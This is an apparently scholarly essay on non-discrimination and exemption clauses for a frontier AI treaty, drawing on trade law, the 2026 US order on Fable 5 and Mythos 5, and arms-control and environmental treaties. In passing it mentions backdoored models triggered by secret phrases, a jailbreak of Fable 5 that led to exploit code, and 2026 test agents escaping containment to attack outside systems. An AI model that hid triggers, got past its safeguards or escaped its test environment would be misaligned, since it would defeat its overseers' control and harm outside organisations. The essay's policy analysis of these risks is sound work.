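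It is harder to settle whether a developer's home state can make its model unlike a domestic one. The European Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the EU Cybersecurity Act raises this question for digital equipment and services in general. *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (Van den Bossche, 2026) explains that the Commission could designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns. Suppliers established in those countries, or with certain ties to them, would become "high-risk suppliers", and customers could no longer use their products for key assets.

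In a legal opinion delivered on 8 September, Geraldo Vidigal, a member of the Amsterdam Center for International Law (2026), finds the proposal incompatible with key WTO obligations. He objects that it discriminates by country, ownership or control and that the EU could use less restrictive measures, according to MLex's *Banning EU cyber suppliers would breach WTO rules, legal opinion says* (2026). A law firm, VVGB Advocaten, requested the opinion, and no tribunal has considered the proposal. The proposal was still at an early legislative stage in September (Freshfields, 2026), so the final rules may differ.

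The EU has a reasonable answer to the charge of discrimination. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) describes the risk as the likelihood that a foreign state will influence a supplier to disrupt a service or compromise a product. Product tests may not reveal this risk. A developer could train a model to behave well until it receives a secret phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase could miss the fault. A government can also order a supplier to switch off a service that has passed every test.

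The American order of June 2026 would fit that description, because a letter from a foreign government disrupted a service in Europe within hours. If the EU designated only rivals without considering whether an ally could do the same, its criterion would start to look like a political preference. Member states have already asked for clearer methods of identifying high-risk suppliers, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026).

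A supplier's home state should count as evidence of risk, but the supplier should be able to rebut that evidence. For instance, if a buyer runs a model on its own computers, the developer's government can't switch the model off, although it could still contain a hidden fault. A supplier that reduced the risk in this way would have a good claim to different treatment from one that kept the model on servers in its home state.

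### How a valid aim failed in *US – Shrimp*

*US – Shrimp* is the leading case on what the chapeau demands. American law required shrimp boats to fit their nets with turtle excluder devices, grids that let sea turtles escape. It also barred shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles in a comparable way. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation and came within an exception, but ruled against the United States because of how it had applied the ban:

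1. In practice, the United States certified only countries with essentially the same programme as its own. It did not ask whether another programme might suit local conditions. It even refused shrimp caught with the approved devices if the country of origin had no certificate.
2. It negotiated seriously with states in the Americas, which led to a regional turtle convention, but not with the four complainants.
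3. It gave countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt and the complainants about four months.
4. Its officials refused certificates without a hearing, written reasons or any route of appeal.

The first of these failures matters most for AI, because the United States discriminated by treating different countries identically. A government would repeat the mistake if it admitted only models that had passed its own laboratory's tests. A foreign developer might have a different way of keeping its model from helping with weapons, and the regulator would exclude the model without checking whether that method worked.

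The United States kept the import ban but applied it differently. New guidelines in 1999 accepted foreign programmes that were "comparable in effectiveness" and let in shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices, even from uncertified countries. American officials also opened talks on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body said that the United States had to make a serious effort to negotiate but did not have to reach an agreement, since otherwise any country could block the measure by refusing to sign.

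An AI treaty could usefully borrow the phrase "comparable in effectiveness", but someone would have to measure effectiveness. Officials can count the turtles that drown in shrimp nets, and testers can count how often an AI safeguard fails against known attacks. Testers have no such count for loss of control, so two governments may disagree for years about whether their safeguards are comparable.

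### The American order of 12 June 2026

The closest thing to a test case for AI is the US government's decision to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News reports about Mythos 5 differed because access to the two models was restored in stages. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from Commerce Department letters quoted by Axios in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

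| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it for general use | Anthropic releases it to a few partners for defending computer systems |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by any foreign national; Anthropic switches it off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | The restrictions remain | Commerce drops the licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees |
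| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the restrictions | Commerce withdraws the restrictions; Anthropic has restored access for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access worldwide | Anthropic says that access is restored, having said the day before that it was still discussing wider access for partners with the government |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that exploited a vulnerability. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

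The department's order was broader than the reasons it gave. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied to foreign nationals from all countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

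Lawyers also disagreed about whether the department had the authority to regulate online access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes its legal authority as plausible but the facts as unclear. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A treaty could avoid this dispute by stating that "access" includes online use.

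### The order under a non-discrimination clause

If a treaty had contained the following sentence, the United States would probably have breached it: "A party that restricts access to a frontier model shall treat like models, developers and users alike, and shall base any difference in treatment on the risk they pose."

The breach is clearest between foreign and domestic users. Under the order, a Russian citizen with permanent residence in the United States could have used Fable 5, while the security staff of a Canadian hospital could not. In practice, both lost access for 18 days. The United States could argue that the effect was therefore equal, but Anthropic cut off everyone only because it had no other way to obey the order. With Mythos 5, access began to differ in practice on 26 June, when American organisations started to regain it. Even then, the department distinguished more by employer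 than by nationality, since it let those organisations' foreign employees use the model too.

The order made no distinction between foreign countries, which is the first failure in *US – Shrimp*. Canada and China do not present the same risk that a model will reach Chinese military intelligence. A government worried about that risk had reason to consider each country's safeguards, but the order did not allow for this. A state that had joined an AI treaty and accepted inspections would have been treated no better than one that had refused.

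The comparison between companies depends on disputed technical evidence. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the government restricted one developer for a danger that its competitors' models also posed. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, though cybersecurity executives made a similar point in an open letter. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked the department whether it had tested all models against the same standard.

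Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also affected, releasing GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. But that request came before the launch, whereas Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties after its launch. War on the Rocks argues that the same process should apply to any developer whose model raises comparable security questions. The sentence in the invented clause would require at least that. It should also cover informal requests, because otherwise a government could avoid the duty by never putting anything in writing.

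The United States would have two serious defences, the first of which is urgency. If officials believed that attackers might use the flaw within hours, they could not have assessed every country and competitor before acting. That urgency justifies a blunt measure for a few days, but the defence becomes less convincing over time.

The other defence is that agents of a hostile state can work from anywhere and may not need the weights. Through a method called distillation, a developer can ask a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train its own. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities in this way. A laboratory that did this could conceal itself by using accounts in friendly countries, so a ban on a few nationalities would be easy to evade. But it could also use American accounts,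 which the order did not restrict.

### Nationality and better measures of risk

Nationality is a weak proxy for whether a user works for a hostile intelligence service. Suppose a hypothetical model has 10 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and 500 users work for such services, of whom 400 are foreign nationals and 100 are citizens or residents. Blocking all foreign nationals would stop at most 400 agents and cut off 5 million people, so one blocked user in 12,500 would be an agent. If 350 of the agents come from a few countries of concern with 200,000 users between them, blocking only those countries would stop up to 350 agents, or about one blocked user in 570.

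The narrower rule is nearly as effective and causes a twenty-fifth of the disruption. It is still crude, since more than 99.8% of the people it blocks are harmless. Both rules would work less well in practice than in theory, because an intelligence agency can obtain a false identity more easily than an ordinary customer can.

A rule based on risk would first ask what the model adds. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its current proposal scores four things:

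- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort a user needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

According to Anthropic's account of its tests, the June jailbreak would score low on the scale's first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. The scale would have helped to compare developers, since anyone can apply it to any model. But companies that sell these models are writing it, and they have reasons to set a high threshold for intervention. A treaty body should have its own testers apply the scale and adjust it.

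The second half of the rule would concern the user. For online access, a developer could verify the customer's identity, ask how they intend to use the model and watch for signs of distillation. A recipient of model weights would have to show that it could protect them from theft. Nationality could still prompt closer checks. A state-owned laboratory in a country with a record of diverting technology should expect more questions than a hospital, but it should also be able to find out how to qualify.

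Risk-based rules can also hide discrimination. A government might accept identity documents only from its own agencies, or write a security standard that only domestic cloud companies meet. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse is open to those who are excluded. The letter of 30 June does badly on criteria and recourse. According to Spencer Fane, it reserves the right to reimpose the restrictions but doesn't define the criteria or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. American officials made much the same mistakes when they certified shrimp imports.

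### "Trusted partners" at the G7

After the June order, the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, held a summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Officials there discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that allied representatives raised it with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a dinner, while CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Lutnick pitched it to them.

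The summit did not adopt the scheme. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and cybersecurity experts to study frontier models and share information, but does not mention trusted partners. It does call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", five days after the United States imposed one that several other leaders disliked. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), President Macron said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform for a number of democracies to set common standards, with ministers to meet in September.

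Whether such a scheme discriminates unfairly depends on how partners qualify. If allies qualify because they are allies, the scheme resembles Brazil's exemption for Mercosur. Being a US ally doesn't make weights in a badly protected data centre any harder to steal. If partners qualify because they verify users and guard the weights, the scheme distinguishes between them by risk, and a tribunal should have little trouble accepting it. The list of 26 June doesn't show which approach Washington prefers, since Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". CEPA worries that access would become a privilege that allies scramble to keep.

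Macron wants his platform for democracies to keep frontier models from authoritarian regimes. A government's treatment of its citizens is relevant to how it might use a model for surveillance, but much less relevant to whether it will comply with a compute cap. A treaty that needs China as a member could not reserve its main benefits for democracies.

### Reserving benefits for members

The best argument for treating non-parties worse is that otherwise they have little reason to join. Suppose a country gains 5 from access to frontier models and loses 3 by accepting the treaty's limits. If every country gets access, it gains 2 by joining and 5 by staying out. If only members get access, it still gains 2 by joining but gains nothing by staying out. These figures are invented, but many treaties face the same problem.

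Article 4 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required parties to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties, and later exports to them as well. The bans kept factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. By most accounts they also helped persuade several countries to join, although cheaper substitutes and financial aid for developing countries contributed too. No WTO dispute appears to have tested the bans.

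Article 4 has a safeguard that an AI treaty should copy. A non-party can avoid the trade bans if the parties decide that it complies fully with the treaty's controls and if it has submitted the required data. The treaty thus penalises a state for failing to control the chemicals, whether or not it has signed. The safeguard fits *US – Shrimp* well, since a non-party with equally effective controls is a country where the same conditions prevail. An AI treaty would need this safeguard because most non-parties would still be WTO members and could bring complaints there.

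The inducement only works if outsiders can't get the benefit elsewhere. The countries that joined the Montreal Protocol early made most of the world's ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas anyone can already download capable AI models. RUSI notes that Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded on Hugging Face. If China stayed out and its companies kept publishing weights, a country refused American models could use Chinese ones. Macron made a similar commercial argument about the June order, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

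Some benefits should go to non-members too. If inspectors learn that AI agents running on a particular model are breaking into hospital computer systems, withholding the warning from a non-member would put patients there at risk and give the agents more systems to spread from. Members could reasonably share warnings with non-members but reserve chips, model access and help with testing for themselves, since these give countries a reason to join.

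### The promise of peaceful use

Article IV of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises its members' right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they observe the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. It also commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and these promises were a large part of what other states received in return for giving them up. Countries that buy frontier models would want a similar promise before they accepted limits on building their own.

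The NPT also shows how hard that promise is to keep. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for selling nuclear materials and technology. Many developing countries have complained that these exporters deny peaceful technology to NPT members in good standing, and that buyers have no say in the conditions. The suppliers reply that Article IV does not oblige any state to sell a particular item to a particular buyer, and that they can't comply with the treaty's ban on spreading nuclear weapons without controlling exports. The treaty's text supports the suppliers on both points, but the complaint that buyers have no say is harder to answer.

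It became harder still in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual condition that a buyer accept international safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. Supporters argued that the exemption brought more of India's civilian reactors under inspection. But it also let a country outside the treaty keep its nuclear weapons and still receive the peaceful technology that members had been promised for giving them up. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol was meant to have the opposite effect.

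A "trusted partners" scheme run from Washington would provoke the same grievance more strongly, because a single supplier would set the conditions. An AI treaty could promise its members access "without discrimination" and still let suppliers refuse a buyer who posed a real risk of diversion, if the parties agreed on the criteria together and an inspector could check how suppliers applied them. The United States might well refuse to give up that much control over its companies' best models. In that case, buyers could probably get no more than a narrower promise that no supplier will refuse a member on grounds it would overlook in an ally.

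## Permitted purposes inside a ban or a limit

A promise of peaceful use is hardest to keep where the treaty also caps training. If hospitals want a model whose training would exceed the cap, somebody has to decide whether medical use justifies an exception. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest published draft agreement that deals with such requests, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think developers are not on track to keep control of AI much smarter than humans.

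The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in training compute. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a developer needs approval, and above 10²⁴ the draft prohibits training. Retraining an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed the upper one. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limits too low than too high because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

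The lower limit would affect more than frontier companies. By one estimate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, those 2,800 or so chip-hours would cost about $8,400, so a university department could exceed the limit in about a week.

The draft treaty's exemptions are in Article IV. A technical body set up by the treaty may authorise them for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can allow a supervised training run above the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between the lower and upper limits.

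Who controls the carve-outs depends on the version of the draft. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. In the version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article IV requires a two-thirds vote of the council to approve a carve-out. That council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and Article III gives each member one vote and no veto. If two-thirds means ten of the 15 seats, any six members could block a carve-out, but the United States and China could not do so by themselves.

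The two-thirds rule would be fairer to a country whose hospitals had been affected by a dispute between the United States and China, but both governments are more likely to sign an agreement that includes the veto.

### A medical model under the draft

Suppose a group of Brazilian hospitals wants a model that reads scans, test results and patient notes and suggests a diagnosis. They could build it in three ways. The compute estimates for each use the rule of six FLOP per parameter per training token.

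| Plan | Compute | With the two-country veto | With the two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new model with 10 billion weights on 1 trillion fragments | 6 × 10²² | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Can go ahead if the agency stays silent for 30 days, though it may extend the deadline |
| Retrain an existing model with 70 billion weights on 300 billion fragments | 1.3 × 10²³ | Prohibited, unless a carve-out covers retraining | The same |
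| Train a new model with 100 billion weights on 5 trillion fragments | 3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without a carve-out, which either country can veto | Prohibited without a carve-out, which needs a two-thirds vote |

Both versions describe what a carve-out does for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and for runs between the two main limits, but neither mentions the separate ceiling on retraining. The middle plan, which adapts a model whose behaviour people already know, may well be the safest of the three, but the carve-outs allow it least clearly.

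The largest plan would go through the version with the veto as follows:

1. The subject itself raises no difficulty. Article VIII encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The compute limit applies all the same.
2. The Director-General has to consider the activity safe, and neither the United States nor China may veto the carve-out.
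3. The hospitals have to train in a monitored facility, because the draft forbids clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else. With 1,000 such chips the run would take about five weeks.
4. Brazil reports the run in advance and hands over all the training code and an estimate of the compute. It also gives the technical body's staff supervised access to the data, which here means patients' records. If they can't see enough of it, the body may refuse the run.
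5. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and give written approval. A new training method would hold up the project even if it made the diagnoses more accurate.
6. During training the body can ask for copies of the unfinished model, and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. It can also require tests of the finished model.

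The supervision is thorough, but the draft has almost no criteria for granting the carve-out. The hospitals don't have to show that they need such a large model or have tried a smaller one. The carve-out has no expiry date, and because the draft grants it to an "activity", one approval for medical technology might cover every later medical model. The body doesn't have to give reasons when it turns down a hospital group.

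The draft also does not count the compute already used to train a model when someone retrains it. Someone who obtained the weights of the finished 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP model could retrain it without approval using anything under 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips can supply in a week. A model that the treaty body approved for diagnosis could therefore be retrained for another purpose with little compute.

### Bans that depend on purpose

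By contrast, Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Those purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on toxicity; and law enforcement. The ban therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, while still allowing a factory to make chlorine for drinking water.

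Intentions are easy to misstate, so the convention also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), describes this as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element. For example, a few grams of sarin might be for testing gas masks, but a warehouse of it would be far more than that testing needs.

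The convention limits the quantities of the most dangerous chemicals allowed for permitted purposes. Guidelines reproduced by the OPCW (2019) reserve Schedule 1, the strictest list, for chemicals with "little or no use" for permitted purposes, among other criteria. Some still have a use, such as a nitrogen mustard that is also a cancer drug. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine without declaring anything. Above that, it needs its government's approval and may make at most 10 kilograms a year. A country may never hold more than a tonne in total.

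The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has nearly the same test. Article I bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes (text reproduced by NTI). But the convention set up no inspectorate to apply the test. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention, and that defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a verification proposal, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. AI developers would make the same objection.

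Inspections explain only part of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member of the chemical treaty, which has inspections, although Wasil and colleagues note that it lost some of its rights as a result. Inspectors can also learn more from the quantity of a chemical than from the quantity of a germ, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent but can grow as much bacteria as it wants from a single vial.

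The test of types and quantities could work for AI training runs, with the data as the "type" and compute as the "quantity". A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors can compare its size with its stated purpose, as they can with a stock of chemicals. Once the weights exist, inspectors can learn little from quantity, because a single copy can be used to make more, as with a biological agent. The test would therefore need to be backed by strict rules on who holds the weights.

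### Exemptions for essential uses

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals allows exemptions that the parties grant one use at a time. Wealthy countries had to stop producing and importing most chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996, but asthma inhalers still relied on them. In 1992 the parties had agreed on conditions for an "essential use". Applied to the Brazilian hospitals, they would look like this:

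| Condition in the ozone treaty | Equivalent for the medical model |
|---|---|
| The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | Better diagnosis qualifies |
| No acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible | A smaller model, or several narrow ones, would not do |
| The user has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions | The run is as small as possible, and the weights are well protected |
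| Existing or recycled stocks are not enough | No existing model would serve, even after retraining |

The hospitals' first attempt would probably fail the existing-stocks test, because they would have to try the retraining plan before asking for a new model. That order is sensible, and requiring it would improve the draft by Scher and colleagues.

The procedure also kept exemptions from becoming permanent. A government nominated a use and an amount, a panel of technical experts reviewed it, and the parties decided, usually for a year or two at a time. Governments requested exemptions for halons, used in fire extinguishers, but the parties granted none for 1994 because recycled stocks were sufficient. They later decided that CFC inhalers approved after 2000 would not count as essential unless they met the conditions themselves, so companies could not create new demand and then claim an exemption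 for it. The exempted amounts for inhalers fell from more than 10,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s to under 200 tonnes for 2015, and then to zero.

The parties apply a looser test to methyl bromide, a pesticide, and it worked less well at first. They accept a use as "critical" if going without the pesticide would cause significant market disruption and there is no feasible alternative. They exempted about 16,000 tonnes for 2005, more than half of it for the United States. Those amounts also shrank to a small fraction over the following years, but American strawberry growers had exemptions for more than a decade. Nearly any AI company could claim that losing a planned model would disrupt its market, so an AI treaty should not accept market disruption as a ground for exemption.

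The CFC exemptions ended because companies invented inhalers that didn't need CFCs. The equivalent for AI would be a more efficient way to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a medical model that needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a year, and its exemption could lapse. But their draft restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose models, because it would let dangerous models fit under the limit too. If that restriction works, some exemptions may always be needed. Progress on methods that help only narrow medical models, where such methods exist, could still make those models' exemptions unnecessary.

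### Permits that a state grants itself

The 1946 whaling convention lets the state that wants an exemption decide whether to grant it. Under Article VIII, a government may give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". The clause mattered little until the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987, killed about 6,700 minke whales over 18 years, and sold the meat. The convention allows the sale, since it requires whalers to process what they catch.

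A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 and won in March 2014, by 12 votes to 4. The Court accepted that a government has discretion over permits, but held that whether a hunt is for scientific research can't depend simply on that government's perception. It then asked whether the programme involved scientific research at all, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It did not examine Japanese officials' private motives.

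The Court found that JARPA II could broadly count as science, but that the killing was out of proportion to it. Japan planned to take about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. It took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, and over seven seasons it caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan said the smaller catch still gave useful results, which made the original targets hard to explain. It had also not seriously studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing, and the programme had no end date. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven of the whales and the other from two.

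Reviewers could use the same questions to identify a weak claim that a training run above the cap was for safety research. Suppose a government authorised a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to study how large models deceive their testers. Reviewers could ask why the study needed a run of that size, whether researchers had first tried smaller models, when the study would end and what they would publish. They should also ask who would use the model afterwards. The whaling convention let Japan sell the meat from whales it caught for research. If an AI clause likewise let a company sell access to its research model, developers would have a reason to present commercial training runs as research.

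But the judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began, and it didn't settle the matter for long. In 2015 Japan started a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and excluded disputes over living marine resources from the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The whales killed in the meantime were a limited loss, but if a tribunal took eight years to rule against an AI model, others would have copied or surpassed it long before then. The Court's test is a good one for a frontier AI treaty, provided reviewers apply it before training starts.

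### Whether anyone can check what a run is for

A narrow model's training data give a fair indication of its purpose. A model trained only on X-rays and radiologists' reports can't write malware. If inspectors found large amounts of computer code and chemistry papers in the data for a radiology model, they would have good reason to ask why.

A model built for a narrow medical purpose can still be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had taken a drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules and made it seek them instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody synthesised them, and designing a molecule is far from making a weapon. But a treaty body that approved this model because it was built for medicine would have missed the risk.

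General-purpose models are harder because the training run has no single purpose. A developer trains on text about nearly everything, and the resulting model can summarise a patient's notes, plan an army's supply routes or answer questions about pathogens. Inspectors can follow a chemical until a factory uses it up making plastic, but model weights aren't used up, so a hospital and a defence ministry can use the same ones on the same day.

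Checking use afterwards would be harder still. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify whether somebody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so inspectors can limit training by restricting the connections between chips. But they can't learn from this what users are asking a finished model to do.

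A declared purpose is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, but it can be a useful basis for limiting what the developer does. If the Brazilian hospitals say that their model is for diagnosis, the permit could require them to keep the weights in a monitored facility, give access only to hospitals and record how the model is used. These conditions would interfere little with diagnosis but would seriously hinder a developer with other plans. The treaty body would still have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, whatever its declared purpose.

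### Research exclusions and tests that escape

Existing AI law mostly exempts research. The Council of Europe's AI convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EU's AI Act exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

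These exclusions are based on the assumption that a system can't hurt anyone until its developer releases it. That assumption failed several times in 2026, when AI agents under test escaped controlled environments and reached the computer systems of outside organisations, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. Those organisations had not agreed to be part of a test and had no way to prepare for one.

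The lawyer Stijn Huijts analysed how the AI Act applies to such incidents. According to his analysis, which PYMNTS summarised in September 2026, the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce risks and report incidents, but it generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. The rule on real-world testing may not help, because it covers tests that a developer deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, and these developers meant their agents to stay inside. An accidental escape is arguably still part of an excluded test. If the agents used a model already on the market, the developer's duties for that model would continue, so the gap is widest for unreleased models, which are often the most capable.

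The Council of Europe's wording is better suited to the problem because its criterion is what a test could do to other people. Before 2026, a developer could credibly have said that an isolated test could not affect anyone else. That claim is now much harder to make about tests in which capable agents practise hacking. But the convention lets each party decide what rules then apply, and it does not require anyone to give notice before such a test begins. California's Senate Bill 53 addresses this more directly by requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models.

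Simply deleting the research exclusion would also have drawbacks. Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the Act's duties could already apply to researchers in many more cases than researchers might assume, and that the paperwork could hold back science. If they and Huijts are both right, the exclusion can exempt an unreleased frontier model that is learning to break into networks while still requiring a university group to do the paperwork.

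That happens because the Act draws the line at release, whereas a frontier AI treaty could draw it according to danger. Small training runs would stay unrestricted, as they do in the draft by Scher and colleagues, though the lower limit should probably be higher than 10²² FLOP to avoid covering university departments. Above that limit, developers would have to secure the model and report incidents from the start of training. Developers would also have to report any test in which an agent reached an outside system without permission, whatever the size of the model and whether or not they thought the incident had caused harm.

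### Whether to exempt safety work

Most safety work needs no exemption from a compute cap. Testing a model means running it, and neither version of the draft counts that as training. Researchers who study a model's internal workings or search for ways around its safeguards also mainly run it. Some experiments retrain a model, for instance to uncover a hidden ability, but they usually need far less compute than the original training.

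The dispute is about new models above the cap, and about new training methods. The case against any exemption for these runs roughly as follows:

- The danger comes from what the model can do, and that is the same whether the people who trained it wanted safety or profit.
- Without exemptions, inspectors who find a run above the cap know at once that it is a violation. With exemptions, they have to judge whether it is the run the treaty body approved.
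- Reviewers will make mistakes, and more approvals mean more chances to make one. If each approval has an independent 1% chance of letting through a dangerous model, 20 approvals a year give a 1 − 0.99²⁰ chance, or about 18%, of at least one such mistake. With two a year it is about 2%.
- Safety research can make AI more capable.

In a well-known example of the last point, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in 2017 for training AI from people's judgements about which of two behaviours they prefer, in part to make systems safer. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT follow instructions, which helped turn language models into a mass-market product. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* would have restricted this method, because it covers any improvement to training methods that raises a frontier model's capabilities and has no exemption for safety research. The version by Scher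 and colleagues is narrower. It restricts only methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or greatly reduce the compute required, but a safety researcher with a promising idea might not know in advance whether it would do either.

Supporters of an exemption can answer that a halt is supposed to give safety research time to progress. Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed halt only after the field had a years-long record of solving the problem of keeping AI aligned with human interests. Researchers can't build that record without trying out safer ways of training, so a halt that prevents them from doing so either becomes permanent or ends without a solution. The chemical weapons treaty permits small amounts of nerve agent for protective work for a similar reason, since researchers need the agent to test gas masks against it.

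This is a strong argument for exempting new methods on small models, but a weaker one for exempting large models. A laboratory can test a gas mask with a few grams of a chemical agent, but a small model may not show the behaviour that makes a large one dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, the research that most needs a large model is also the least safe to do. Someone who thinks that dangerous abilities grow gradually, with warning signs, would see less risk in going slightly above the cap under supervision, and more to learn from it. This question is unsettled, and it is probably the main reason informed people disagree about the exemption.

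Some also hope that AI could do much of the safety research itself, which might justify training a more capable model for that purpose. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems of this kind may be unable to solve the problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to rely on. Even if they are somewhat too pessimistic, a treaty body would find an application to train such a model almost impossible to assess, because it would have to trust the model's research to find out whether trusting models was safe.

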